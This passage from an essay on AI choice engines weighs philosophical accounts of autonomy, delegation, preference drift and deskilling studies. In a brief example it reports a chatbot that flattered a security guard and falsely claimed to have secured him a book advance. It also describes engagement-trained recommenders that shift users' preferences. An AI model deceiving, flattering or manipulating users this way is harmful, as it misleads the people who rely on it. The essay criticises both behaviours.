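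Rowland ran a further survey in which both lives were equally happy. Of 81 people, 73 said that the stranger should choose reality. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that participants could not answer that the two lives were equally good, and that the stranger could choose reality without giving up any happiness. Anyone who thinks there is even a small chance that reality matters should then choose it. Rowland replies to the first objection that only one of the 73 said the choice made no difference when explaining their answer, but he has no such reply to the second.

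The story of Ana and Ruth has the same weakness. If we ask which woman did better, many readers will probably say Ana, since they can favor her without giving anything up. A more demanding question is how much Ana would give up to choose for herself. If the engine's choice would be $500 better for her than the car she would pick on her own, she might still prefer to choose. If it were $10,000 better, she might not. Her answers would show roughly how much she cares about choosing, which is more informative than knowing that she prefers it when it is free.

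Status quo bias could also affect those answers, because people today are used to choosing their own cars. Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, uses what Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord call a reversal test, which makes the option people have been rejecting the status quo. For choice engines, we could ask whether people who had always let an engine choose their cars would give up $500 per car to start choosing for themselves. Most might well refuse. Defenders of choice engines would say this shows that we value choosing only because we are used to it, while McCord would attribute the refusal to what years of relying on an engine do to people. The test would expose the bias in our own answers, but we still wouldn't know whose answers to trust.

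Even a perfect survey would measure only what people want. Nozick held that contact with reality is important whether or not we want it, and that we want it because it is important. McCord needs a similar claim about autonomy for his objection to cover a case where Ruth is happy to let the engine decide.

### Doctors, friends and car salesmen

A welfarist, who thinks that only people's welfare matters in the end, can accept most of McCord's argument. She can agree that a score based on outcomes and options leaves out who did the judging, so Ana and Ruth tie even though only Ana judged for herself. Accepting this does not commit her to any view about what is valuable. She can also worry that losing skills may lower welfare later. She rejects only the claim that Ruth is missing something important even if Ruth's life never goes worse as a result.

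A welfarist can ask what there is to complain about if nobody is worse off. She can add that a welfare score's failure to show whose judgment produced the result is a fault only if the score was supposed to show it. McCord could answer that she is assuming what she needs to prove, since she relies on the disputed score to show that nobody is worse off. Nozick gives a similar warning in discussing the experience machine, writing that people who settle every case by applying their own theory can never discover a case that the theory gets wrong. But McCord can't assume the opposite either. He quotes Mill's remark that a person whose desires are not his own has no more character than a steam engine. Readers who already value that kind of character will find the remark persuasive, but a welfarist can still ask what makes it valuable.

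The welfarist can also point out that we rely on other people's judgment all the time. A patient with an infection takes the antibiotic her doctor prescribes without reading the clinical trials. A man who knows nothing about wine lets a friend order. Hardly anyone thinks these people have lost control of their lives, and Ruth seems to have done much the same thing.

The example of a doctor prescribing an antibiotic is a good reply to anyone who thinks that every accepted recommendation is a loss. It works best when the adviser is finding the means to something the person already wants, as when a patient wants to get well and the doctor knows which drug will help. If she had cancer and had to choose between a longer life and a less painful one, a doctor who decided without asking her would also be setting the standard for her. Ruth's recommendation engine calculated her fuel costs, which is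 like choosing the antibiotic, but it also assumed how much she cares about performance. Some patients would want the doctor to decide even about cancer treatment, and whether that decision can still be their own depends on how they hand it over.

Ana may also be the wrong person to compare Ruth with. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) warns that people may take on values built into language models without noticing, but it also says to ask what AI advice is replacing. Without the engine, Ruth might have bought whatever the salesman suggested, or the brand her father always drove. In that case the engine would have replaced someone else's judgment, and she would have lost no autonomy. She might have gained autonomy if the engine showed her cars she would never have considered, or if she spent the free weekend deciding whether to change careers.

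These replies are more convincing for a car than for the system McCord describes at the start of his essay, which also advises people on insurance, investments, medical treatment and careers. A patient can trust her doctor about antibiotics partly because she makes many other decisions herself. If Ruth let the engine decide nearly everything, she could no longer point to other parts of her life in which she used her own judgment. The welfarist would still say that a perfect engine had not made her worse off. Anyone who disagrees has to think that running one's own life has value even when somebody else could run it just as well.

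## What makes a choice a person's own, and whether a delegated choice can be

Anyone who thinks people should run their own lives needs to explain what makes a choice someone's own. The explanation can't require freedom from all influence, since everyone learns what to want partly from parents, teachers, friends and advertisements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes autonomy as the capacity to live by reasons and motives that a person takes as her own and that don't come from manipulation or other distorting forces. Most philosophers would accept something like this, but they disagree about when a motive is her own and which influences distort it.

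Suppose Nadia, a 29-year-old paralegal who is tired of her job, tells an AI adviser about her grades, her savings and how much she likes being around people. It recommends nursing over law and teaching, and she enrols in a nursing course. Whether this decision was her own may depend on details that don't affect her salary or how many careers were open to her.

### Four accounts of ownership

In a 1971 paper, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, such as wanting a cigarette, from second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires. His unwilling addict craves a drug but does not want the craving to move him, so when he takes the drug he is not doing what he really wants. By this test, Nadia's choice is her own if she wants to be moved by her wish to be a nurse, even though an AI gave her the idea. In *Recommended Selves*, Brown (2025) uses Frankfurt's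 test as one part of authenticity and gives the example of a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents. She wants to practice law enough to go to work every day, but she doesn't endorse that desire and would rather be a painter.

Gerald Dworkin developed a similar view, in which autonomy is the capacity to reflect critically on one's desires and to accept or change them. In an early version, he also required that the reflection be free of manipulation and deception. Without that condition, Nadia's wish would count as autonomous even if an AI had shaped both the wish and her approval of it. Dworkin set no limits on what people could endorse. He accepted that an autonomous person could be a follower or even a slave, so someone who decided, after thinking it over, to do whatever an AI told her could also be autonomous.

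Critics object that people's reflective preferences may be a response to bad circumstances. In *Autonomy, Agency, and Responsibility*, Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) describe an employee whose boss finds her so useful that he keeps promoting equally qualified colleagues instead. She comes to think the management jobs weren't attractive anyway. She endorses staying where she is, but she formed that preference because she had few other opportunities.

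John Christman tries to deal with such cases by considering how a preference came about. As Rubel and colleagues explain, he requires that a person be able to reflect on her values and act on them, and that she would not feel alienated from those values after sustained reflection, including on how she acquired them. Suppose nursing schools secretly paid for Nadia's recommendation. Her choice fails Christman's test if, on learning this, she would feel cheated and could no longer see nursing as part of her own life story, however happy she is now, but it passes if she would shrug and say that she loves the work.

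Christman lets Nadia judge her own history, so he doesn't need the list of forbidden influences that an outside standard would require. Such a list is hard to draw up, because, as Bonicalzi, De Caro and Giovanola (2023) point out in *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, it is hard to separate influences that undermine autonomy from ordinary causes without being arbitrary. But the employee whose boss passed her over might look back and approve of how she came to prefer her job. David Enoch, who questioned idealized desires, thinks her approval would not be enough. In his work on adaptive preferences, he argues that preferences shaped by injustice lack autonomy.

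Joseph Raz was more concerned with whole lives than with single choices. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he described the autonomous person as part author of her own life. She needs the mental abilities to make plans, independence from coercion and manipulation, and an adequate range of options. Raz imagined a man trapped in a pit who can decide only things like when to eat, sleep or scratch his ear, and a woman on an island who has to spend all her time and thought escaping a fierce animal. Both make choices, but neither has the range of options needed to shape a life.

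An AI adviser could help Nadia become more of an author in Raz's sense by suggesting careers she had never heard of. Accepting one recommendation would do little harm if she made other large decisions herself. Rubel and colleagues distinguish such local choices from control over a life as a whole. Their example is Bari, whose family expects her to cook, care for relatives and obey her husband, but gives her a lot of freedom in how she does it. Someone who let an AI set the direction of her life and chose only the details would be in a similar position, even if her family put no pressure on her.

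In *Autonomy as Non‐alienation, Autonomy as Sovereignty, and Politics*, Enoch (2022) divides autonomy into two values. A person has sovereignty when she has the final say, and non-alienation when her life fits her own deep commitments. Enoch assumes that, other things being equal, a life is better for being shaped by the person's own values and choices. A person can have one kind of autonomy without the other. If a government assigned Nadia to nursing and the work suited her values perfectly, she would have non-alienation without sovereignty. Brown's lawyer had the final say but is alienated from the result.

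The distinction helps explain the uses and limits of the idealized chooser. In *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, Enoch uses it to defend the claim that what people *would* agree to can matter morally even if nobody asked them. If an AI correctly predicts that an informed, unbiased Nadia would choose nursing, that is good evidence that nursing fits her commitments, but it doesn't replace giving her the final say.

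In *How nudging upsets autonomy* (2024), Enoch argues that a nudge need not violate either value. A nudged person can still have the final say, and the result can still suit her. But she may lose the connection between the two, in which the result suits her because she had the final say. He compares this to ideas about knowledge and achievement. In a standard example from that literature, an archer shoots skillfully, one gust of wind blows the arrow off course and another blows it back, so the arrow hits the target but not because of the archer's skill.

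The table applies the four accounts to different versions of Nadia's story.

| What happens | Endorsed on reflection (Frankfurt) | History she would accept (Christman) | Author of her life (Raz) | Final say and non-alienation (Enoch) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She takes the top suggestion without thinking, and it happens to suit her | Yes | Probably | Yes, if she makes other large choices herself | Both, but unconnected |
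| She loves nursing, but would feel cheated if she knew that schools had paid for the advice | Yes | No | No, because of the manipulation | Both on the surface, but unconnected |
| She picks nursing to please her mother, and wishes she cared less about pleasing her | No | Probably not | Mostly | Final say only |
| The government assigns her to nursing, which suits her | Yes | Depends on how she sees the assignment | No | Non-alienation only |
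| Nursing is the only training she can get, and she comes to like it | Yes | Probably | No | Both, unless she only adapted to injustice |

Frankfurt's test is the easiest to pass and explains the least about McCord's worry. Ruth, who bought the hybrid that the website recommended, could endorse her purchase wholeheartedly. Thomas, who could have gone either way about his operation, would also approve of whichever option his doctor steered him toward. Enoch's account comes closest to McCord's complaint because it can explain what is missing when a person is free to refuse and happy with the result but contributed almost nothing to it. A welfarist could reply that someone who only wants a good result shouldn't care how much of it was due to them.

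### Choosing not to choose

Sunstein's strongest reply to critics like McCord is that making people choose can override their wishes. In *Choosing Not to Choose* (2014), he argued that people often prefer to leave decisions about health or retirement plans to an institution they trust, and may be willing to pay for this. He uses the term "choice-requiring paternalism" for making them decide anyway, for their own good. A college would practice it by refusing to admit Nadia until she wrote an essay comparing nursing with two other careers.

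He thinks the decision to delegate should depend mostly on the costs of deciding and the costs of mistakes. It makes sense to delegate when

*D*(self) + *E*(self) > *D*(delegate) + *E*(delegate),

where *D* is the cost of making the decision and *E* is the expected cost of errors. Suppose Nadia would need ten hours to choose a health plan, which she values at $250, and would lose another $300 on average through mistakes. If a recommendation engine takes almost none of her time and its mistakes cost $200, she saves $350 by delegating. Sunstein also counts the value of learning and of developing one's own preferences, which can favor choosing for oneself. Those benefits would be small for a health plan and probably much larger for a career.

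The reply is a good answer to anyone who thinks autonomy means making every decision personally. Frankfurt and Dworkin would agree, since a person who wholeheartedly wants someone else to choose acts on her own will when she delegates.

However, the reply covers only people who chose to delegate, which may not include the employee who left his pension envelope unopened. An app can also make delegation the default by showing one recommendation and hiding the comparison behind a menu. By Sunstein's standard, we should then ask whether its users were informed and unbiased about delegating. Present bias could easily affect that decision, since the relief is immediate and any loss of skill comes later.

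Sunstein's remedy is to ask people whether they want to choose or would rather accept a default. McCord could accept this, since he objects to what engines do to judgment, and that doesn't commit him to making anyone compare cars. But a person's initial consent doesn't settle whether later choices are her own. An employer who hires a manager has chosen to delegate, but she loses control of what happens in her name if the manager pursues his own aims and hides the accounts.

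### What keeps a delegated choice her own

A delegated choice can plausibly remain a person's own if she sets the aims, can inspect the reasons for the result, can take the choice back, and keeps enough judgment to know when she should. A patient who takes an antibiotic usually meets all four conditions. She wants to get well, she can ask the doctor why he chose that drug, she can see another doctor, and she can tell if she isn't getting better. Carla, who told the car-recommendation engine how to weigh savings, noise and styling, set her own aims. Ruth did not, because the website's recommendation was based on an assumption about how much performance mattered to her.

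Most recommender systems don't meet the condition about aims. Brown reproduces a simplified formula for ranking posts on social media, in which Pr means the predicted probability of something happening:

value = 1 × Pr(like) + 3 × Pr(comment) + 10 × Pr(share) + 4 × (expected viewing time) − penalties for fake accounts, low-quality news and clickbait.

The formula leaves out what users *want* to want. Brown argues that a system would have to ask people about this, since it cannot learn it from behavior alone. Twelve seconds spent on a video could mean that the user enjoyed it, disliked it or was just talking to someone in the room.

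Nadia's adviser did ask her, but she may not have decided how much a secure job matters compared with an interesting one. Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, discusses a person choosing between becoming a physician to help others and becoming a philosopher to pursue truth. Neither career is better for her overall, but they are too different for her to be indifferent between them. On one view, she can still make a reasoned choice by committing to one of the values. A conversation with an AI might suggest that she wants to be someone who takes responsibility for other people's well-being. Villiger thinks that if she recognizes this as a reason and adopts it, it becomes hers, even though an AI suggested it. If she only asks the AI what to do and obeys, she has not acted on a reason of her own.

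This distinction is sensible but hard to apply, because a tired person might "adopt" any flattering reason. One check is whether the reason affects anything else she does. If Nadia says she became a nurse to take responsibility for others, but that reason never affects her other decisions, she may only have repeated what was on the screen.

The condition that people can inspect the reasons for a recommendation matters because they otherwise invent explanations. Brown imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim who sees a lot of content aimed at conservative Muslim women. Farah concludes that she must be behaving like a conservative and starts avoiding her conservative relatives. But the system may have shown her the content only because many Muslims live in her neighborhood. Telling her that "users like you" watched it would help only if she also learned whether "like you" referred to her behavior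 or her address.

Farah needs to know what caused the recommendation, because she treats it as evidence about herself. Nadia mainly needs reasons for becoming a nurse, such as the pay, the hours and the number of vacancies, and she can check those without knowing how the AI works. But she would need to know the causes to find out whether a nursing school had paid for the advice or whether the AI had suggested nursing because she is a woman. The causes are harder to explain than the reasons. Brown notes that engineers still lack the technical means to explain the most sophisticated recommenders, and that some systems add explanations afterward that reveal little about how they work.

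Being able to take a choice back is usually a good safeguard, but not always. A man who locks up his savings until he turns sixty, knowing what he is giving up and why, has made a choice that is his own partly because he can't undo it. Mill refused to extend this reasoning to a person who sells himself into slavery, because he gives up the freedom that was the reason for letting him decide. A permanent agreement to follow an AI in everything would be closer to Mill's case than to the locked savings. Dworkin's account would permit it if the person had reflected properly, while Raz would say that she had stopped being the author of her life.

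How much judgment a person has to keep depends on what she has delegated. The Cosmos Institute's *Is algorithmic mediation always bad for autonomy?* distinguishes technologies that extend people's abilities, arrange their options, imitate their judgment or replace it. Autopilot replaces some of a pilot's work, but pilots still know how to fly, and people who oversee automated content moderation still write rules and review difficult cases. The essay argues that autonomy shrinks when a machine carries out the task, but can survive when people design and oversee the work in this way. It also warns that people who never practice judging may remain formally autonomous but lack the habits that autonomy requires.

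Nadia needs to notice when the adviser's recommendations stop fitting her, but she doesn't need to know as much about careers as it does. Friends or colleagues can help her notice. Ji (2026) argues in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that this help is unevenly distributed. A student with professional parents can treat an AI's career advice as one opinion among several. For a student who knows nobody in the field and can't afford a wasted year, the same advice may become the main guide to the future. Even if both students have an equal right to refuse the advice, the first has far more help in deciding whether to.

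Even a delegation that meets all four conditions may be unsuitable for some decisions. In his later work on authority, Raz held that people should defer to someone who knows better only when getting the right answer matters more than deciding for themselves. Few people would let an algorithm choose their spouse, however carefully they had set its aims. Careers are a less clear case, and people will reasonably differ about how much of the decision they want to make alone.

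### Systems that ask questions

In *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, Koralus proposes that AI should help people reach their own judgments instead of steering them toward a result. His model is a good philosophy tutor, who makes sure a student has considered the main questions but doesn't try to convert her to the tutor's view. The two may disagree at the end, and the student may not know what the tutor thinks.

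He bases his argument on the observation that someone else's question can change a person's mind without making the new view any less her own. Suppose a student believes that knowledge is justified true belief. Her tutor asks about a man who looks at his watch at noon, sees that it shows noon, and believes it. His belief is true and he has a good reason for it, but the watch is broken. Most people decide that he doesn't *know* the time, and many then give up the definition. If the student gives it up too, her new view is as much her own as if she had thought of the example herself.

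Koralus says a judgment is in "erotetic equilibrium" (from the Greek word for questioning) if the person would keep it, by her own standards, whichever of an appropriate range of questions she considered. She doesn't need to consider them all. If she has stocked her fridge with care, she can eat whatever she finds there, since she would probably make the same choice after thinking about health and cost. That is less likely if the fridge is full of cake and champagne.

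For Nadia, this would mean an adviser that asked how she would feel about working nights, or about caring for patients who don't recover. In a similar example from Brown, a mother asks her son, who wants to be an oncologist, how he would feel about giving patients bad news several times a month. She tells him nothing he couldn't have worked out himself, but he may not have thought about what it would be like.

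Questions can also steer people. Koralus describes a customer in a hurry who would normally order fish and vegetables from a good restaurant nearby. The delivery app asks whether she has seen what is most popular today, and she orders that for fear of missing out. She would reject this reason if she thought about it. Koralus therefore requires the system itself to aim at the truth and at judgments that would survive further questions. He also wants users to control their own systems, keep their conversations private and be able to choose among competing providers.

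This is a better answer to McCord than a "Best For You" label, but someone still has to decide which questions are appropriate. Koralus would draw them from communities of people who seek the truth about a subject, and he admits that a tutor's own views influence which questions she asks. An adviser that always asked about debt and never about boredom could push Nadia toward nursing without recommending anything. But Nadia can at least see the questions, and can add her own or compare them with another adviser's.

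Questions also take time. If an adviser asked Nadia twenty questions about her choice of career and she spent three minutes on each, she would need an hour, which is little time for such a big decision. But if she answered five questions at the same pace about each of thirty small choices a day, she would spend seven and a half hours on them. Koralus recognizes that endless questioning leads to skepticism and paralysis, so he asks only that people respond to important questions when they come up. A person enjoying dinner with friends doesn't have to consider whether they would like other company even more.

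Many people won't make even a modest effort to control what a system recommends. Brown considers surveys, outside services that re-rank a user's feed, and recommenders that people could talk to, but reports that many users see no value in the controls platforms already offer. But Brown also describes an experiment by Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song, who let people set limits on their phone use that were hard to override. Without being paid to, 78 percent set binding limits and kept them through the final weeks of the study. Their use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent. People seem more willing to make one decision that covers many later ones than to keep correcting a system, which suggests that an adviser should occasionally ask about a person's aims and then apply her answers.

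More control could also prevent useful surprises. The BBC journalist Ellie House realized she was bisexual after Netflix and Spotify kept recommending shows and music with lesbian or bisexual themes. If the services had shown her only what she asked for, she might not have seen those recommendations. Brown suggests a system could tell users about such a pattern and ask whether they want more recommendations like these. A career adviser could likewise include a few suggestions outside a person's stated aims and label them as such.

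### Choices that change the person

All this assumes that people have aims to consult, or can form them by thinking. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some choices are transformative. People can't know what it is like to be a parent until they become one, and they may judge by different standards afterward, as the woman deciding whether to marry might, so asking themselves what they want now can't settle the choice.

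Villiger argues that an AI cannot fill this gap even with extensive data, because its prediction cannot be both about parenthood and based on the person's own values. Villiger considers a proposed medical tool that would predict what patients want by combining population data with their own emails and posts. Applied to parenthood, the tool might detect that someone watches a lot of baby videos. To infer from this that she would value being a parent, it has to assume that people who watch such videos tend to value parenthood, which it can only learn from other people. If it relies only on her own past, it has no information about her as a parent.

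The prediction can still be useful if his argument is right. If nine in ten people with Nadia's background were glad they had become nurses, she would have a good reason to consider nursing, and she could decide that the risk was worth taking. But the figure wouldn't show that she already prefers nursing, and an adviser that presented it as her "best match" would be misleading her. Villiger points out that even a perfect forecast would leave open how she should weigh what she wants now against what she would want after ten years as a nurse, because that is a question about values.

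Ji calls the resulting danger the "illusion of opting". The term comes from Edna Ullmann-Margalit's work on big decisions. In Ji's version, a person *opts* when she knows she is making a life-changing choice and is aware of what she is giving up. She *converts* when something overtakes her agency and gives her new values, and she *drifts* when she enters a new life in small steps without noticing that she is committing herself. Ji argues that AI can make conversion or drift look like opting. Nadia may see a ranked list, click on nursing and fill in the forms, feeling throughout that she is making a decision, but never consider what sort of life she is choosing.

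One of Ji's examples is a security guard in Guangdong. Over several months, a chatbot praised the poems he wrote, claimed to have negotiated a 100,000-yuan advance, and told him where to meet an agent. When nobody came, he took a train to the company's office in Hangzhou to demand an explanation. This is mainly a case of false information, which people already have good reasons to condemn. A better illustration is Ji's student, who is not lied to but sees the future as more settled than it is. The student chooses computer science because AI makes it look valuable, then finds that AI is automating the entry-level jobs.

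Ji's argument is conceptual and does not measure how often this happens. People drifted into careers long before chatbots, and Ji accepts that people can drift into lives that turn out well. To show that AI makes matters worse, we would need to compare people who use it with people who rely on parents, school counselors or luck. An AI that asked Nadia what she would be giving up might make her less likely to drift.

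Ji's proposals are useful even if the problem is less new than Ji suggests. A recommendation should come with a statement of the values it assumes and what the system cannot predict. It should also take account of the person's circumstances, including how well she could recover from a mistake. Companies and institutions should record why a system recommended a path and help people return to the alternatives if that path fails. For example, a college could let Nadia transfer her credits, or a law school could hold a place for her for a year. These arrangements cost money, and Ji does not work out who should pay.

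Being able to reverse the choice protects Nadia less here than it would with a car. After ten years as a nurse, she may judge her decision by standards she learned on the ward, and she will probably approve of it. She might have approved of law just as much if the adviser had ranked law first. Paul suggests that people facing such choices ask whether they want to discover what the new life is like and who they would become. Nadia can ask herself that before she enrols, and she can also spend two weeks following a nurse through night shifts. Those two weeks would take far longer than a conversation with an AI and wouldn't show her what the tenth year is like, but they would give her some experience of her own to judge by.

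## What repeated reliance does to preferences and judgment

Nadia chooses a career once or twice in her life, but people choose dinners, films and weekend plans hundreds of times a year. An adviser with little influence over any single choice could still change a person through repetition. Her preferences might move toward whatever it recommends, and her judgment might weaken because she seldom uses it. McCord expects both. Either can happen without the other, since someone can acquire new tastes and still judge shrewdly, or keep her old tastes but forget how to choose things that suit them.

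### How the match can improve when the engine learns nothing

Suppose Tom uses an app that plans his dinners. He would like 20 percent of them to be vegetarian, but the app always plans for 70 percent. Each month, eating what the app suggests moves his own wish a fifth of the way toward the app's figure. The rate is invented for illustration. After *n* months, the gap between what Tom wants and what the app plans is

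gap = 50 × 0.8ⁿ percentage points.

| Months | Share Tom wants | Share the app plans | Gap | Match (100 minus the gap) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 70% | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 30% | 70% | 40 | 60 |
| 2 | 38% | 70% | 32 | 68 |
| 5 | 54% | 70% | 16 | 84 |
| 10 | 65% | 70% | 5 | 95 |

After ten months only about 11 percent of the original gap remains. The app's match with what Tom wants has risen from 50 to 95, although the app has learned nothing about him.

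An app that did learn could produce the same scores. If Tom went on wanting 20 percent and the app moved a fifth of the way toward him each month, the gap and the match would follow exactly the same path. More generally, let Tom close a fraction *a* of the gap each month and the app a fraction *b*. The gap then shrinks by the factor 1 − *a* − *b*, and the two end up at

(20*b* + 70*a*) / (*a* + *b*) percent.

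The match depends only on the sum of *a* and *b*, but where Tom ends up depends on how that sum is divided between them. If he and the app each close a tenth of the gap every month, they meet at 45 percent. A company that tracks only the match can't tell these cases apart, because it would also need to know what Tom wanted before he installed the app.

This is a problem for any measure of welfare based on satisfied preferences. Ruan (2026) writes in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* that a system can become very good at satisfying wants that it helped to create. In the Cosmos Institute essay, McCord uses "constitutional drift" for the longer process in which the system takes over from the person in setting priorities. At "time one" her preferences are her own, at "time two" the system has partly shaped them, and by "time ten" they have almost completely converged with its recommendations.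 She feels throughout that she is becoming more rational.

Tom's case shows that this could happen, but he converges almost completely only if nothing pulls him back. Tom also eats with friends and remembers the meals he grew up with. If those influences moved him a tenth of the way back to his original 20 percent each month, he would settle at about 53 percent, and a third of the gap would remain. The drift also depends on the number of rounds. Ten rounds of dinner plans take less than a year, while ten rounds of car advice would take most people a lifetime. McCord doesn't estimate how fast the drift happens.

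Tom may also be glad of the change, perhaps because he had never eaten a good lentil curry before and now loves them. Christman's test is whether Tom still accepts his new taste once he knows how he acquired it. His answer might depend on whether a lentil company had paid for the menu, but the match would be 95 either way.

### Deciding which changes are acceptable

The same problem arises with the recommender systems that choose videos and posts. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, worry most about systems trained to keep users engaged over long periods. Some tastes are easier to serve than others, perhaps because more content exists for them, so this training rewards a system for moving users toward those tastes, even if no designer intends it.

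The researchers propose that a company estimate these changes before it releases a new system. The company would first train a model on records of what past users saw and chose, to infer their preferences and predict their next choices. It would then use the model to simulate each user's future under the new system, treating each predicted choice as if the user had made it.

The company would next compare that future with a baseline of changes it considers safe. In the researchers' notation, *x*ₜ is the item a user picks at step *t*, *u*ₜ is her preferences under the new system, and *u*ₜ(safe) is her preferences under the baseline. Multiplying an item by a set of preferences gives its value to someone who has them. The distance from the baseline is

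*D* = Σ E[*x*ₜ · *u*ₜ − *x*ₜ · *u*ₜ(safe)],

where E is the expected value and the sum runs over all the steps. For Tom, *D* would compare how much he likes his new dinners with how much he would have liked the same dinners if his tastes had followed the baseline. If the answers are close, the app has probably not changed him much in any way that matters for dinner.

Carroll and colleagues tried two baselines. The first is the user's initial preferences, which they call a very crude choice because it makes every change suspect. The second is the preferences she would have developed if the system had shown her content at random. This is a practical substitute for their ideal baseline, which is how her tastes would develop if she could see everything on offer and had full control over the process.

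The idea was tested on simulated users, whose "true" preferences could be looked up. The table shows how valuable the chosen items were, judged by each set of preferences.

| Preferences used to value the items | Trained for long-term engagement | Trained for immediate engagement | Long-term training with a penalty for drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences | 7.49 | 5.71 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | −0.08 | 1.99 | 6.21 |
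| Preferences after random content | −1.09 | 2.01 | 4.57 |

The system trained for long-term engagement served users best when judged by their current preferences, but gave them nothing of value when judged by the preferences they started with. A company that looked only at current preferences would choose the system that had changed people most. Penalizing preference drift largely solved this problem but reduced engagement by about 30 percent. The researchers describe that reduction as slight, though a company might disagree.

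The experiment shows that the method can work, but it doesn't show that real recommenders behave this way. The researchers built a setting in which manipulation would benefit the recommender. They adapted their simulated users from an economic theory by Bernheim and others in which people partly choose preferences that will be convenient to have. They also had to assume they knew how preferences lead to choices. They note that nobody had yet measured how much preference manipulation occurs in practice.

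Choosing the baseline is harder than doing the calculation. The simulated users' preferences drifted even when they saw random content, though in the opposite direction from where the trained systems pushed them. If most of the recipes in Tom's app contain meat, random dinners would probably make him want more meat. Someone has to decide which changes are acceptable, as well as what counts as a bias.

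As with car recommendations, a company could avoid part of the difficulty by using a real comparison group. If a random half of new customers planned their own dinners for a year while the other half used the app, any later difference in tastes between the two groups would show the app's effect, but not whether that effect was good.

### Mill's argument from exercise

McCord's worry about judgment comes from Mill, who held in *On Liberty* that people exercise perception, judgment and even moral preference only when they make a choice. A man who does something because it is the custom makes no choice, so he gets no practice in seeing or wanting what is best. Mill thought that mental and moral powers, "like the muscular powers, are improved only by being used". McCord applies Mill's argument about custom to the choice engine.

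The substitution works for Ruth, who ordered the recommended hybrid within five minutes, but not for someone who compares a recommendation with her own view before accepting it, because she has made a choice in Mill's sense. Mill's "only" is also too strong, since people learn a good deal about judging from teachers and from watching others choose badly.

The comparison with muscles also suggests limits to the damage. A woman who takes the elevator at work won't lose leg strength if she cycles home, and someone who lets an engine pick her insurance may still make difficult judgments all day at work. Weak muscles also recover with training, and weakened judgment may recover with practice.

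McCord calls the cycle of deference and weakening judgment a ratchet. Whether judgment keeps weakening depends on how fast it fades when people defer and how fast it grows when they decide for themselves. If Ruth's judgment lost one point each time she deferred and gained four each time she decided, she would hold steady by deciding for herself one time in five. If it lost four points and gained one, she would have to decide four times in five. Nobody seems to have measured these rates for choices about cars or careers, so McCord turns to evidence about schoolwork and coding.

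### Practice with AI, then a test without it

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), the first study McCord cites, describes an experiment with nearly a thousand high school students in three grades. In their math classes, some students practiced with a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT, some with a tutoring version that guided them through the steps, and some without AI. Students with the ordinary chatbot did 48 percent better in practice than those without AI, but 17 percent worse on a later exam that everyone took unaided. If students without AI averaged 60 points on the exam, the chatbot group would average about 50.

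The tutoring version raised practice performance by 127 percent and largely removed the harm to exam performance, but its users were not clearly better at math than students who had practiced alone. Students who used the ordinary chatbot often asked it for solutions and did not realize they had learned less.

Hamsa Bastani told Knowledge at Wharton that she worries people who use AI tools as a crutch won't build fundamental skills. Her concern is that people will fail to learn a skill, rather than lose one they already have. It applies most directly to a teenager who has used a choice engine since her first purchase, and less to an adult who compared cars on her own for twenty years before trying a choice engine.

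Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, examined whether people gave up on problems as well as whether they got them wrong. In three randomized experiments with 1,222 people in all, some participants could use GPT-5 while they practiced fractions or reading comprehension. The researchers then removed it without warning and gave everyone three more problems, which they could skip.

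| Experiment | Solved, after using AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first version | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second version | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The large gap in the first row is partly suspect because the researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three practice problems, and a weak student with AI could meet that requirement by copying answers. In the second version, they screened everyone with a test before the AI was available, and the gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to 6. The remaining difference in skipping could have been due to chance.

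How people used the AI seemed to matter a lot. In the second version, 61 percent of those with access said they used it mainly to get answers, and this group later solved 65 percent of the problems. Those who asked for hints solved 76 percent, almost the same as people who never had AI. The groups had similar scores at the start, but people chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for hints may have been keener to learn.

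Liu and colleagues suggest that people who get answers in seconds come to feel that working alone takes unreasonable effort, which makes them more likely to ask again. They add that people who never work alone don't find out what they can do. This would be a ratchet much like McCord's, but each session lasted only about 15 minutes and the test followed immediately. Participants' pay also didn't depend on their answers, so some may have skipped problems out of annoyance at losing the tool.

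*Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) found no clear harm in a similar experiment, where the assistant explained how to approach a problem and gave the complete answer only when explicitly asked. In the study, 704 adults in the UK practiced fractions. On the later test, those who had practiced with the assistant got 62 percent right, and those who had practiced alone got 65 percent. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the study was too imprecise to rule out substantial harm.

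Fewer than 40 percent of the people with this assistant ever asked it for a complete answer. Maier and colleagues think that having to ask discouraged people. Those who asked more often did worse on the test, even after the researchers controlled for their confidence. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles, reports a similar result. People used a simulated AI more when its help cost them less, and those who asked for help did worse once it was gone. The amount of reasoning they still did on their own mattered more than how often they asked.

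This suggests that a choice engine's page layout may matter as much as the quality of its advice. A site that opens with "Best For You" gives people the complete answer before they ask for it. It would be closer to the assistant that did no measurable harm if it opened with questions about mileage and passengers and showed its recommendation only after the user clicked a button.

### Skills people already had

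Evidence about the loss of established skills is more limited. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reviews Budzyń and colleagues' study of doctors who perform colonoscopies. The doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of colonoscopies before their clinics introduced AI. Afterward, they found them in 22.4 percent of the colonoscopies they did without AI, a drop of about a fifth.

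This result is more worrying than poor performance during fifteen minutes of fraction problems, because these were experienced people doing their real jobs. But the researchers compared two periods and did not randomly assign the AI, so changes in the patients or the workload could have contributed to the result.

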